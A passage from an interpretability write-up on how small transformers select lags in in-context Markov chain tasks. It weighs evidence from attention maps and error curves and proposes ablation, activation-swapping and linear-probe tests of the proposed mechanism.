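The nearest parallel is *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), which trained models to solve several regression tasks at once. With two heads per task, each task was handled by its own pair. With three heads for two tasks, all three heads contributed to both tasks, and one had both positive and negative weights. The model still performed nearly as well as separate solutions. So gradient descent can find ways to share heads when there are too few for each task to have its own pair, and those ways can include subtraction. This makes a similar solution for lags more plausible, but it isn't evidence that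 the lag-choosing models contain one.

### What matching maps and errors can establish

The few-head models give good reason not to rely on attention maps. Their maps look consistent with the construction, but a trained single-head model outperforms the single-head construction, so the two must differ in some important way.

Attention maps also don't show what a head moves, which matters even for ordinary induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that promote these heads, and found that a score based on what a head attends to and copies worked better than one based on the attention pattern alone.

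The evidence is also stronger for some layers than for others. The first-layer match is fairly convincing, because the attention weights themselves have to carry the shares, and they follow transition probabilities that the model had to learn. The third-layer match shows only that the model selects the right token, which any successful solution has to do. The maps match least in the second layer, where the possible mechanisms differ most.

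Equal errors are even weaker evidence. Once a sequence is long enough, any reasonable method picks the right lag, so the error curves can distinguish between methods only on short sequences. Similarly, in the mixture task, the researchers say that their five-layer model performs about as well as two-step mirror descent, but they don't claim that it carries out those two steps.

Sequences unlike those in training provide a harder test. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) worked out how an ideal Bayesian predictor would respond to such sequences, and then tested transformers on them. In one test, where they shuffled the token labels, they predicted a remaining loss of 2.237 bits and measured 2.309.

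A similar test of the average-lag explanation could use a long sequence from the A and B chain, with lag 1 in the first half and lag 3 in the second. The construction's average shares would be about 0.32 for lag 1, 0.29 for lag 2 and 0.39 for lag 3, so it would choose lag 3. The average lag would be about 2.07, so a model that relied on it, with thresholds halfway between the usual values, would choose lag 2.

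### Testing the mechanism directly

Ablation would show how much each second-layer head matters. In the three-head construction, each head holds about a third of the evidence, so removing one should hurt performance mainly on short sequences. If the heads divide the evidence differently, removing one could reduce performance much more.

How researchers remove heads and how many they remove both matter. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removes heads in two ways, by blocking them completely and by replacing their attention scores with the mean, and compares the results with removing random heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing six heads from Pythia 410M reduced its accuracy at continuing repeated sequences by 43%, while removing all 11 heads that met a threshold for induction eliminated it. The lag-choosing models are small enough to test every combination of second-layer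 heads.

Swapping activations between two sequences, one with lag 1 and one with lag 3, would show where the model keeps the evidence. The test would replace the second-layer output at the last position of the lag-1 sequence with the one from the lag-3 sequence. If the model works like the construction, the third layer should then read two places back in the lag-1 sequence and use the token there. If nothing changes, the evidence may be at the candidate positions, and swapping activations there should work instead.

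The swap has to come before the third layer reads the token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of how a model chooses the next panel of an image, swapped the outputs of the heads that attend to the panels. This transferred the letter from the other image every time, but it moved only what those heads had read, not the choice of panel. Swapping the third layer's output would have the same flaw, because that output already contains the selected token.

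To find out what evidence the second layer stores, researchers could train a linear decoder to estimate the total share of each lag from that layer's output at the last position. If a single-head model uses only the average lag, the decoder should recover the average accurately but do worse on the three separate totals. If it recovers all three totals from the whole sequence, the model must have a better way of storing them than the average lag alone.

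Successful decoding shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could change the stored total for one lag, leave everything else alone, and see whether the third layer's attention shifts to that lag.
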